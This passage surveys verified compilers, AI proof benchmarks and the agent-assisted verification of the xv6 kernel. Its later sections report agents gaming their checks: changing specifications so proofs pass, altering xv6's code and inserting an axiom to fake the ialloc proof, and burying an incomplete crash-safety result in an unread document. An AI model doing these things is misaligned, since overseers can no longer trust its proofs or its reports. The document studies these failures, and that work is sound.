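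A variable is live at some point if the program may still read its current value. The states of the original and translated programs match if both programs are at the same line, their memory is the same, and every *live* variable equals its register. Suppose the states match just before line 3. Both `a` and `b` are live there, so R1 equals `a` and R2 equals `b`. The original sets `c` to `a + b`, and the translation sets R1 to R1 + R2, which is the same number. Afterwards only `c` is live, and it equals R1, so the states match again. The same argument works for the other lines. By induction, the translated program prints what the original prints for every input.

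If a faulty allocator puts both `a` and `b` in R1, line 2 overwrites `a` while it is still live. With input 10, R1 becomes 14 and the program prints 28 instead of 24. The proof fails at line 2, where the states no longer match.

Finding a good register allocation is a hard search problem, and CompCert's search method is difficult to prove correct, so Leroy's team left it unverified. Instead, a small verified checker examines each allocation the search produces and confirms, among other things, that variables which would interfere with each other never share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops. A language model can likewise write a proof that a proof checker then verifies.

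The first version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which 76% was proof. That is much less than seL4 needed. One reason may be that CompCert is written in Rocq's own language, so the proofs could reason about the compiler's code directly instead of through a formal model of C. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 12% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 2. CompCert now accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and generates code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. *Closing the Gap* (Schommer, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2017) reports that it was also the first verified optimising compiler on the commercial market.

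In Leroy's account, what remained to be trusted was:

- the formal models of C and of the processor's assembly language;
- the parser, the assembler and the linker, which joins compiled files into one program;
- the tools that turn the Rocq text of CompCert into a program that runs;
- Rocq itself, which worried him least.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, removes several of these. Its proof extends down to machine code. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so the theorem covers the compiler's machine code.

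### Testing the theorem with random programs

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they had built to generate random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the executables and compares checksums of the program's variables. If one compiler's result differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong.

Random C programs are difficult to use as tests because they are usually meaningless. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that it leaves to the compiler, and a program that depends on any of them can legitimately give different results under different compilers. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code are there to avoid generating such programs. The method would miss a fault that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers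 give the same wrong answer.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the team tested, including compilers routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. It miscompiled a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to the result of a logical test. That result is always 0 or 1, so the function should return true, but the compiled code returned false. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Leroy's team then extended the proof to cover the implicit conversions between number types that had caused some of the bugs.

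Two more bugs came from the formal model of PowerPC assembly language. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which is too large for the instruction's 16-bit offset field. The model did not include that limit, so the proof could not detect the mistake. The unverified assembler rejected the instruction. This seems the more worrying kind of fault, because it affected code the proof covered.

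The researchers found none of the optimiser bugs that were common in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, Csmith could no longer find any cases where CompCert's development version generated wrong code. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles them. The tests still provide good evidence that the proof alone cannot, because they ran compiled programs on real processors and did not depend on CompCert's formal models.

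### A compiler for firewall rules

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how, after the four-day proof of a CertiRocq compiler pass, the developer had agents extend the result to programs that never terminate. This matters for infrastructure because controllers are meant to run indefinitely. In July 2026 Basis used a language model to formalise in Rocq the nftables firewall's rule language, its bytecode, a compiler between them and an optimiser. The work uncovered two bugs in the existing Linux tooling.

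nftables is the packet filter built into Linux. An administrator writes rules, a tool compiles them into bytecode, and a small virtual machine inside the kernel runs the bytecode on packets, as Ubuntu's documentation explains. So a firewall has a compiler in it, and a mistake there can open a port that the administrator believes is closed.

Take a rule that drops TCP packets for port 502, which the industrial protocol Modbus uses. In simplified form, the bytecode would be:

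```
read the protocol;           if it is not TCP, go to the next rule
read the destination port;   if it is not 502, go to the next rule
drop the packet
```

Semantic preservation here means that, for every packet and every state of the firewall (such as its list of open connections), the bytecode gives the same verdict as the rule. A compiler can break this by mishandling byte order. Networks send the high byte of a port number first, while most processors store the low byte first. A compiler that failed to convert between the two would turn 502 into 62,977. The firewall would then drop harmless packets and, if its default is to accept, let Modbus commands through. A test that only checked whether the rule loaded without an error would miss the bug.

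An optimiser must also preserve verdicts, which can depend on the order of the rules. If one rule accepts everything from an engineer's workstation and the next drops everything for port 502, swapping them would block the workstation's traffic to that port. Deleting a rule that can never match leaves verdicts unchanged. Merging two rules may also preserve verdicts, but if each rule counts the packets it matches, the counts change. The definition of behaviour therefore has to specify whether counters matter.

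As with CompCert, such a theorem relates formal definitions, which have to describe Linux correctly. The kernel's virtual machine is written in C, and a Rocq proof about bytecode does not by itself show that the C code runs the bytecode as defined. Leroy suggests checking definitions by having experts review them, testing an executable version, and proving that they agree with someone else's definitions. For a firewall, a natural test is to reuse Csmith's method and compare the verdicts that the formal definition and a Linux machine give for the same rules and packets.

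Code that reads the rules can also fail before any translation starts. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KRKYEBGE · nftables* describes a memory fault in the existing tool's parser for JSON rules. The parser overwrites a pointer to one kind of object with a pointer to another, and whoever supplies the JSON file controls half of an address that the program later reads from. According to the report, an attacker could plausibly build on this to run their own code. A proof about the translation of rules would not exclude this fault.

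A correct compiler also does not make the rules sensible. *Iptables-Semantics* (Diekmann and Hupel, 2026), an older project with handwritten proofs, addresses this problem for iptables, the predecessor of nftables. It defines in Isabelle how iptables filters packets, and provides verified methods to simplify a complicated set of rules and to check that it blocks packets with forged sender addresses. It handles unfamiliar match conditions with a third truth value, "unknown". A utility could use both kinds of proof, one to show that its rules block what they should and one to show that the bytecode follows the rules.

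### Proving the compiler or proving its output

Engineers can also leave the compiler unverified and check its output. The seL4 team did this by showing that GCC's machine code refined the C code. Leroy calls this method translation validation, and observes that an unverified compiler combined with a verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. The need to verify the checker is easy to overlook. The Linux kernel already checks programs in another bytecode, eBPF, before running them, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's search for logic bugs found more than 100 flaws in that checker.

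One can also prove a property of the machine code directly, without relating it to any source code. Leip (2026) argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that this greatly reduces the trusted base and works for programs from any compiler or language, including hand-written machine code. A power company could, in principle, check such a proof for a controller whose source code it has never seen. Language models have made this approach much more practical. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the compiled code of 123 libraries, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) covers the encryption code of the messaging service Signal.

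The drawback is that the proof covers only one compiled program. A new compiler version, or even a different optimisation setting, can change the machine code and break the proof. The proof also requires an accurate formal model of the processor, and Leip concedes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

The better remedy probably depends on how often the program changes and who changes it. A cryptographic library has a few releases a year and runs on millions of machines, so proving each release is reasonable, particularly if an agent can repair the old proof. Each site has its own firewall rules, however, and an administrator may need to change them within minutes during an attack, which leaves no time for a new proof. A verified compiler's proof applies to the new rules as soon as they are written.

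Verified compilers are becoming more practical for small languages, few of which could justify the years of work that each language used to need. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a new language and automatically proves the compiler correct, without hints written to guide the proof.

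## Language models tested on seL4 proofs and verification benchmarks

To estimate how likely a language model is to complete a proof, researchers test it on many theorems and count how many it proves. A power company could not predict an agent's next attempt from its success on one compiler proof. The seL4 project is a popular source of theorems because its engineers have already stated and proved tens of thousands of them about a real operating system kernel. Other tests use collections of smaller programs, and some also require the model to write the code or the specification.

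### How a test on existing proofs works

One seL4 theorem states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), swapping two valid capabilities doesn't create any. The engineers' proof has three lines. The first replaces the name of the swap operation with its definition. The second repeatedly applies two tactics, which are commands that transform the statements left to prove. One simplifies those statements, and the other reasons backwards from the postcondition through the operation. The third line ends the proof.

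To test a language model, researchers remove a theorem's proof and give the model the statement, often with some related definitions and lemmas. The model writes new proof steps, and Isabelle either rejects a step or returns the new proof state, which lists the available facts and the statements still to prove. The theorem counts as proved only if nothing is left to prove and the proof contains no placeholder.

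In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove this theorem. Both models failed, even after several rounds of error messages, because they misused the backward-reasoning tactic and cited lemmas that do not exist. The researchers did not run either model as an agent that could look things up in the seL4 files.

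### Searching for a proof one step at a time

He and colleagues, who work mainly at Nanjing University and ETH Zurich, trained a small model to do one job, which is to suggest the next step from the current proof state. They cut 26,081 existing seL4 proofs into 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step that followed it. They then trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on these pairs. Their system uses it in a best-first search:

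1. The system takes up to five of the most promising proof states, and the model suggests 128 next steps for each.
2. Isabelle runs every suggestion. When it rejects one, a conventional program tries to repair it, either by combining the cited lemmas with a different tactic or by replacing a nonexistent lemma with one that has a similar name.
3. Other tools discard new states that duplicate earlier ones or that have a counterexample.
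4. The system scores the remaining states and starts again from the best.
5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic solvers, tries to finish from the 16 best states.

The score of a state reached after *L* steps is

(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to step *i*. Every logarithm here is at most zero, so without the division by *L* each further step would lower the score, and the search would rarely follow a long proof to its end. Discarding bad states also saves a lot of work. For one theorem about integer overflow, the model suggested 8,445 steps, and only about 2,200 of them led to states worth exploring.

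The system proved 77.6% of roughly 2,790 theorems that were not in its training data. Sledgehammer, one of the system's components, proved 40.3% of the same theorems on its own. The two may not have had equal time. The paper gives a two-hour limit for every method, but also reports that about 19% of the system's proofs took longer. Without those proofs, the system's rate would be about 63%.

Other experiments changed one part of the system at a time. Without Sledgehammer, the trained Mistral model still proved about 60% of theorems. With the same search but no training on seL4, it proved none. Specialised training also evidently made up for much of the Mistral model's disadvantage in size. On a sample of 200 theorems, the full system proved 70%, while DeepSeek v3.2, a far larger general-purpose model, proved 52% with the same kind of search, Sledgehammer and a supply of similar proof steps.

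### Which theorems stay hard

The system did best on short proofs. The theorems it proved account for 36% of the lines in the engineers' original proofs, and it proved about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. Most failed searches went more than ten steps deep before running out of attempts.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 80% of the effort of writing proofs. They gave it the opening lines of each human proof and measured how many lines it needed to finish the proof. But almost all of the 80% comes from theorems the system proved without any help, and the estimate gives a theorem with a one-line proof the same weight as one with a hundred-line proof. Even when given nine-tenths of the human proof, the system could not finish 14% of the theorems. The 36% seems a better guide to how much proof writing it would save.

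Running the search with a commercial model cost about $4.10 per theorem. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 theorems in the dataset would cost about $120,000, compared with roughly $3.5 million for designing, coding and proving the original kernel. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because it would fail on the theorems whose proofs make up most of the proof text, and human experts had already stated every theorem.

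### AutoReal and the comparison with earlier results

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, which also uses a 7-billion-parameter model trained on seL4 proofs. AutoReal writes a whole proof at once, explaining each step, without feedback from Isabelle. Isabelle then checks up to 256 complete attempts per theorem. In February 2026 the team reported that AutoReal had proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%) and 243 of 451 theorems (53.88%) from three cryptography projects outside seL4. The researchers wanted a model small enough for companies to run on their own computers, which would suit a utility that does not want to send its control software to an outside firm.

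Zhang and colleagues compare the 51.67% with 27.06%, the best earlier result on seL4, but acknowledge that a direct comparison is difficult. The earlier result came from Selene, a system that prompted GPT-4 and was tested on a different sample of 340 theorems. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own theorems with the newer GPT-4o, it proved 5.6% of them. The choice of theorems and the test conditions can evidently change a score severalfold.

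| System | seL4 theorems | Source of lemmas | Limit per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, GPT-4 | 340, sampled | files the theorem depends on | not comparable | 27.06% |
| Selene's method, GPT-4o | about 2,790 | examples in the prompt | 120 minutes | 5.6% |
| Sledgehammer alone | about 2,790 | automatic selection | 120 minutes | 40.3% |
| He and colleagues | about 2,790 | model's own suggestions, with repair | 120 minutes (stated) | 77.6% |
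| AutoReal | 660 | those in the human proof | 256 attempts | 51.67% |

AutoReal also succeeded mostly on short proofs. Its 341 successful proofs contain 670 steps, about two each. It proved 89 of 123 theorems about capDL, a language for describing how capabilities are distributed in a system, but only 13 of 46 about the C code's refinement of the executable specification.

All these percentages come from small or old models, so they are a poor guide to what AI can prove in late 2026. Agents running frontier models now complete whole projects, such as the 102-day proof of the xv6 kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on all 4,257 lemmas at the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and concluded that the model can write proofs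 for such developments fully automatically.

### Proving a given lemma and finding the right one

AutoReal receives each theorem along with the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. In an experiment on 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this list and 24 without it. An engineer proving a new theorem has no such list. The system from Nanjing and Zurich had to name its own lemmas, and about 61% of the errors in its failed searches came from names that did not exist.

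PROMISE, a system by Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), retrieves earlier proofs that passed through a similar sequence of proof states and reuses their steps. It also selects lemmas that suit the current goal. The language model needs no extra training, and success rates on seL4 theorems rose by up to 26 percentage points over earlier methods.

Inventing a lemma is harder than finding an existing one. *Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing proof agents could not discover helper lemmas, and so did worse as programs grew. Tests on finished projects mostly hide this weakness because people have already divided the work into lemmas. The seL4 engineers, for example, had to work out which invariants their proof needed, but a model tested on that proof is given each invariant as a finished statement. A model could therefore prove every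 theorem in the seL4 files and still be unable to verify a new kernel.

Some newer systems do propose lemmas. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which is based on the observation that most of a program's proof is routine and a few steps decide whether it succeeds. The system sends simple goals to automatic tools that need no language model and saves expensive reasoning for the rest. One of its agents suggests helper lemmas that several goals could share, and the system tests each suggestion on random values before trying to prove it.

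### Whether the models had seen the answers

The seL4 proofs are public, so a language model may have read them during training. This makes its score on seL4 a less reliable predictor of how well it will do on software nobody has verified before, although the proofs it writes are no less valid.

Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training data and found that 94% of AutoReal's successful proofs differed from the human ones. A separate study by He and colleagues found little textual similarity between its system's proofs and the originals, and less as the proofs got longer. In one case, the system replaced a one-line proof about the kernel's fault handler with 29 steps. These checks are good evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could also memorize the idea of a proof and write it differently. The Mistral model's failure without further training is more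 convincing evidence against memorization, because it proved no theorems despite whatever seL4 material was in its original training data.

Related lemmas can cause a subtler kind of leakage. If researchers split a project's theorems at random, the training data will contain lemmas from the same files as the test theorems, often with similar proofs. He and colleagues therefore also tested theorems from three parts of seL4 that they had left out of training. The success rate was 70% on these theorems, compared with 80% on a random sample. Leakage may explain part of the drop, but the held-out theorems also have more complicated dependencies.

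A newly verified program is a better test, since no earlier proof of it exists. The agent may still adapt a proof of something similar, as in the CertiRocq project.

### Benchmarks where the system also writes the program

*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested whether models could write a program together with its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three verification languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while a Lean user writes the proof explicitly. The three sets contain different tasks, so the differences in scores may partly reflect the tasks rather than the languages. However, on 157 tasks tested in both Dafny and Verus, at least one model solved 87% in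 Dafny but only 47% in Verus.

The specifications vary in quality. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) kept only 423 of the 7,141 Lean tasks for a rerun with newer models. It excluded collections whose specifications were automatically translated from ordinary text or Python code, or came partly from code scraped off the web.

*CLEVER* (2025) starts from English descriptions of 161 small problems. For each one, the system must write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed all four stages for one problem.

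Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three agents, and the best completed 59. Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark. The researchers found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Two of the problems depended on mathematical conjectures that were open at the time. Agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and proved programs for about 90% of the problems with sound reference specifications. Claude solved 151 of 157 feasible problems when it worked from its own specifications, but the agents judged whether those specifications were valid, and the researchers only inspected the judgments.

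In 21 of the faulty references, the writers had misinterpreted the English description. The most common mistake in expressing a specification in Lean, which affected 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose the substation parser's specification should require that *if* the length is at most 64, the parser copies the data. With "and", it would require that the length *is* at most 64 and that the parser copies the data. No parser could satisfy that specification, because an attacker can send a length of 252.

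Such faults can also defeat CLEVER's equivalence check. To show that specifications *P* and *Q* are equivalent, a system proves that

for every program *f*: *f* meets *P* on all inputs exactly when *f* meets *Q* on all inputs.

If no program can meet either specification, the statement is true however different *P* and *Q* are. Claude proved two equivalences that were vacuous in this way. Writing the program did not reliably expose bad specifications either, since Claude produced verified programs for 34 problems with faulty references.

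### Newer scores and larger tasks

A model's score also depends heavily on the tools it has. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 without agent tools. The models wrote each program and then had 50 attempts at the proof, with Lean's error messages provided between attempts. Claude succeeded on 15% of the 189 Lean tasks in Verina, and GPT-5.1 on 19%. Each model succeeded on only one of 153 tasks from VeriBench, which includes standard Python functions and some security problems. Tests had already caught mistakes in more than a third of the VeriBench programs. The current version of VeriBench has 884 tasks (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, *VeriBench*, 2026).

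By contrast, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, an earlier version of the CLEVER audit, found that agents scored close to the maximum on the correct parts of both CLEVER and Verina. Its agents received the programs and only had to prove them correct, so tools alone do not explain the gap between the two studies.

By October 2026, small tasks hardly distinguished the best systems. CoCo-Prover reached 100% on two benchmarks of single functions, again with the programs and theorem statements supplied, but 60.5% on *Vero* (2026), which consists of whole software repositories. Results are higher on *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which takes 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including compilers and protocols. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents solved between 93 and 100 theorems in a 100-theorem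 subset. The best score fell to 89 under a stricter rule that excludes proofs using disallowed axioms. An extra axiom is one more assumption that must be trusted without proof, so a buyer of verified software should ask which rule the supplier used.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove.

### A RISC-V interpreter written and proved in half an hour

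In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent a whole small project instead of a list of theorems. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, had to write an interpreter for the 47 basic RISC-V processor instructions from their descriptions in the manual. It wrote the specifications, program and proofs in Rocq within 30 minutes, and nobody intervened after the start. About half of the 1,859 lines of Rocq were specifications and proofs, and a tool translated the program into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran on 98 million fuzzing inputs without crashing.

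The agent did not finish the same task in Dafny within 30 minutes, although Dafny had the highest scores in the vericoding benchmark. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave the agent no information about the cause, whereas Rocq displayed the exact statement that remained to be proved. The comparison had only one run in each language, but it suggests that automatic solvers help with small functions and that detailed feedback matters more as projects grow.

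The proofs do not cover the translation to C++, which Fang and Xiong assumed to be correct. Rocq's integers have no upper limit, but the C++ program stores them in 64 bits. A similar mismatch caused the fault in the substation parser. The values here are below 2³², so ordinary sums fit easily.

The specifications are a bigger weakness because the agent wrote them itself. For example, the JALR instruction jumps to a computed address and saves the return address. Its specification requires the target address to equal the result of a helper function, and the program computes the address with that same function. If the agent had misread the manual when it wrote the function, the program and its specification would contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed. A separate theorem states that the target address is always even, which would catch some mistakes but not, for example,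 a wrong offset. A language model also wrote the 265 tests, possibly with the same misreading. Comparing the interpreter with an independently written formal model of RISC-V would be a much stronger check.

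## xv6: a kernel verified with AI agents in 102 days

RISC-V International, the organisation behind the RISC-V standard, has adopted an independent formal model of RISC-V written in Sail, a language for describing processors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used this model in 2026 to verify a whole operating system kernel with AI agents. Zeldovich also worked on Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries.

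Xv6 is a teaching system from 2006, modeled on an early version of Unix and later ported to RISC-V, according to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Its file system and drivers run inside the kernel, unlike in seL4, which is a microkernel. The kernel runs on eight processor cores at once, and interrupts can arrive in the middle of its operations. It was not designed for verification. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days, including building its framework, MachCSL.

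### A theorem about the console

The main theorem describes the computer from the outside, as a sequence of power-ons, power-offs and characters going in and out of a text console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the theorem permits only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors as output. For example, if memory runs out, the shell (the program that reads commands) may print `exec echo failed`.

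The theorem also covers simple combinations of commands, and files that persist after a restart. Suppose the user types `echo again > f`, which writes "again" to a file, then restarts the computer and types `cat f | grep a`. The output must be `again` unless an error occurs.

The theorem is true only if most of the system works. The kernel must load the right program from disk, keep other programs out of its memory, move it correctly between cores and recover the file system after a power failure. A buffer overflow in any of that code could make the theorem false.

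Some commands fall outside the guarantee. `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell, and from then on the theorem permits any output, even after a restart. The user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox, which stops it from opening or deleting files. The program can still write to the console and could print a fake prompt, so the theorem permits any output, but only until the next restart.

Even in these cases, the kernel keeps its own guarantees:

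- **Integrity.** The kernel maintains its invariants at every instruction, so it never frees the same memory twice or jumps to an arbitrary address.
- **Isolation.** No user program, however malicious, can corrupt the kernel's memory or enter the kernel except through its official entry point.
- **Crash safety.** The file system on disk stays consistent whenever the power fails.
- **Hardware safety.** The kernel never uses memory or a device in a way that the formal model leaves undefined.

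xv6's crash safety depends on its log header fitting within one disk sector. xv6 first writes changes to a log, then writes a header listing them, and only then copies them to their final places. After a restart, it copies whatever changes the header lists, so a half-written header could corrupt the file system. Each disk block consists of two sectors, and the disk is only guaranteed to write a single sector completely or not at all. The header fits in the first 124 bytes of its block, and therefore within one sector, so a power failure leaves either the old header or the new one. The proof also establishes that xv6's driver never turns on the disk's write cache. With the cache on, the disk could report a header as written before it was.

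All of these are safety properties, so a kernel that froze and printed nothing would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested xv6 in an emulator and it did print, but they did not prove that it must. The verified kernel still halts on purpose when certain internal tables fill up. The xv6 theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's data, which seL4's confidentiality theorem does under its conditions. Both gaps would matter in a substation, where an attacker may be able to do damage just by freezing a controller.

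### The computer in the proof

The Sail formal model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as translating an address, fetching the instruction and checking for interrupts. To describe a whole computer, Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk controller that uses direct memory access. They also added power failures, which can happen between any two steps.

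The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This meant proving some strange-looking code correct. For example, xv6 at one point divides the distance between two addresses by 360. GCC's code shifts the number right by three places, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies it by a 19-digit constant instead of dividing by 45.

The trick is easier to see with 8-bit numbers, where the constant would be 165. Since 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1, multiplying by 165 undoes a multiplication by 45 if the processor keeps only the lowest 8 bits. To divide 90 by 45, it computes 90 × 165 = 14,850 = 58 × 256 + 2, and keeps the 2. This works only for multiples of 45, so the proof had to rely on the distance always being a multiple of 360.

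### Separation logic

When two cores each add 1 to a shared counter, one of the additions can be lost. Each core loads the counter, adds 1 and stores the result. If the counter is 5 and both cores load it before either stores, both store 6. If each instruction is treated as a single step, two cores running these three instructions can interleave in 20 ways, and eight cores in about 370 quadrillion, which is too many for a proof to go through one by one.

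Separation logic avoids this by keeping track of ownership. The statement

`count` ↦ 5

means that `count` contains 5 and that only the owner of this statement may read or write `count`. Ownership works like a token that nobody can copy. The rule for each instruction requires the tokens for the registers and memory it touches, and leaves everything else alone.

To share the counter, the cores use a lock, a word *l* in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it. The lock has an invariant:

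either *l* ↦ 0 and the lock holds the token for `count`, or *l* ↦ 1 and a core holds that token.

The proof of the addition then goes as follows:

1. The core calls `acquire`, which writes 1 to *l* and reads the old value in a single indivisible instruction.
2. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, and `acquire` tries again. If it was 0, the core takes the token.
3. The core loads, adds and stores. No other core can have the token, so the proof can treat this core as if it were alone.
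4. The core calls `release`, which requires the token back and sets *l* to 0.

A general theorem about the logic then guarantees that the result is correct under every interleaving. MachCSL builds on Iris, the Rocq framework for concurrent programs, and applies the same idea to hardware. When the disk driver submits a request, it gives the disk controller the token for the memory involved, and it gets the token back when the request completes. The proof therefore accounts for every byte the disk reads or writes by direct memory access.

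### From single functions to the whole kernel

A specification normally states what is true when a routine finishes, but a processor never finishes. It runs one instruction after another until the power goes off, and an interrupt may send it elsewhere at any moment. MachCSL therefore states specifications in terms of running safely forever. For `acquire`, the specification is roughly:

if the processor starts `acquire` with the required tokens, it can run safely forever, provided that it can run safely forever from the return address with the lock's token as well.

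Whoever calls `acquire` has to prove the part after "provided". These proofs fit together function by function, back to the first instruction after power-on.

User programs need different treatment because nobody knows in advance what they contain. The isolation proof covers any instruction a program could run. It shows that after each instruction, either the program is still running and cannot reach the kernel's memory, or the processor has jumped to the kernel's handler, which has its own proof. One unexpected case was a RISC-V instruction that lets an ordinary program put its core to sleep. This is harmless here because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but the researchers had to extend the invariant to allow it.

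Some of the hundreds of intermediate specifications, many drafted by agents, could easily be meaningless. For example, a specification that requires the same token twice can never apply, so a proof of it is worthless. The final theorem protects against this because its proof starts from the actual bytes of the kernel and the disk and must show that every invariant holds at power-on. The theorem's conclusion mentions only the computer and its console, with no separation logic. If two functions have incompatible specifications, Rocq rejects the final proof.

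People therefore don't need to check the intermediate specifications, but they do need to check the final statement, which is longer than the `echo` example suggests. It depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, 1,591 of which describe the permitted console output. Most of the others describe memory and devices. The RISC-V formal model adds about 21,000 lines. Altogether this is about 1.6% of the Rocq text, which leaves much less to check but is still a lot to read carefully.

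### What the people did

The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in up to eight sessions at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts totaling 160,000 words, about three times the length of their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". In the long ones, the researchers told the agents which abstractions to use.

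Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents effective at proving things but poor at inventing abstractions. In the file system, the agents first wrote every specification in terms of the contents of individual disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. After Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce abstract files and directories, the agents could complete the proofs. Similarly, for concurrency, people had to decide which function or lock should own which token before the agents could do the proofs.

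The researchers also had to organise the files to keep agents from changing the specifications. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof shared a file, and agents would change the specification to make the proof easier. Putting them in separate files made it clear which files an agent was supposed to edit.

### Where the agents failed

When a task was badly defined, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to a proof. One agent, asked to prove that arbitrary user programs are safe, began to formulate theorems about every possible instruction and memory content. The remedy was to stop the agent, discard its work and start again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problems, which improved as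 they watched the agents fail.

Other agents could sometimes help instead. One agent had been stuck for about two days on the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. The researchers had two more agents review its plan, which went back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

The most worrying failure concerned `ialloc`, which finds a free inode (the record that describes a file on disk) for a new file. The agent had to prove that no other program could change the inode in the meantime. On one attempt it changed xv6's code so that the proof would succeed, and on another it added an axiom in place of the missing part of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the changed code because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6. They noticed the axiom because an automatic check listed every axiom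 the final theorem used.

The agent had failed to prove the statement because the statement was false. When xv6 deleted a file, it marked the inode as free before giving up its reference to it. In between, a second program could create a new file with the same inode and delete it. xv6 would not free the inode then, because the first reference still existed, and would not free it later either, so the inode stayed unusable until the next restart. The agent did not notice this bug. Reporting that it could not prove the statement, and why, would have saved time.

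An agent did notice another problem, but recorded it in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Near the end of the project, they asked whether all the parts were complete, expecting a yes, and learned that crash safety was not. The theorem assumed that each restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, not with the disk as the crash had left it, so it established nothing about crashes.

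### The bugs

The paper's abstract reports 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`, a program that searches text. Two more were in the formal model of RISC-V and its translation to Lean.

| Part | Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| File system | marks an inode as free too early | inode unusable until restart |
| File system | lets programs use deleted directories | kernel halts |
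| File system | no overflow check on the number of links to a file | kernel halts |
| File system | leaves a partly failed write out of the log | file contents change back later |
| Scheduler | turns interrupts on too early | misses a program that is ready to run |
| Program start | does not clear old instructions from the cache | core runs an earlier program's code |
| Processes | changes a process's parent without the right lock | conflicting changes |
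| Processes | `kill(0)` marks an unused process slot | a later program dies as it starts |
| Serial port | two routines write without a common lock | lost output |
| Boot code | leaves a page-table feature switched off | unhandled traps on standard hardware |
| `grep` | treats a very long line as the end of the input | ignores the rest |
| RISC-V formal model | updates a page-table entry without checking it | a removed memory mapping comes back |
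| Lean translation | evaluates both sides of every "and" and "or" | wrong processor behaviour |

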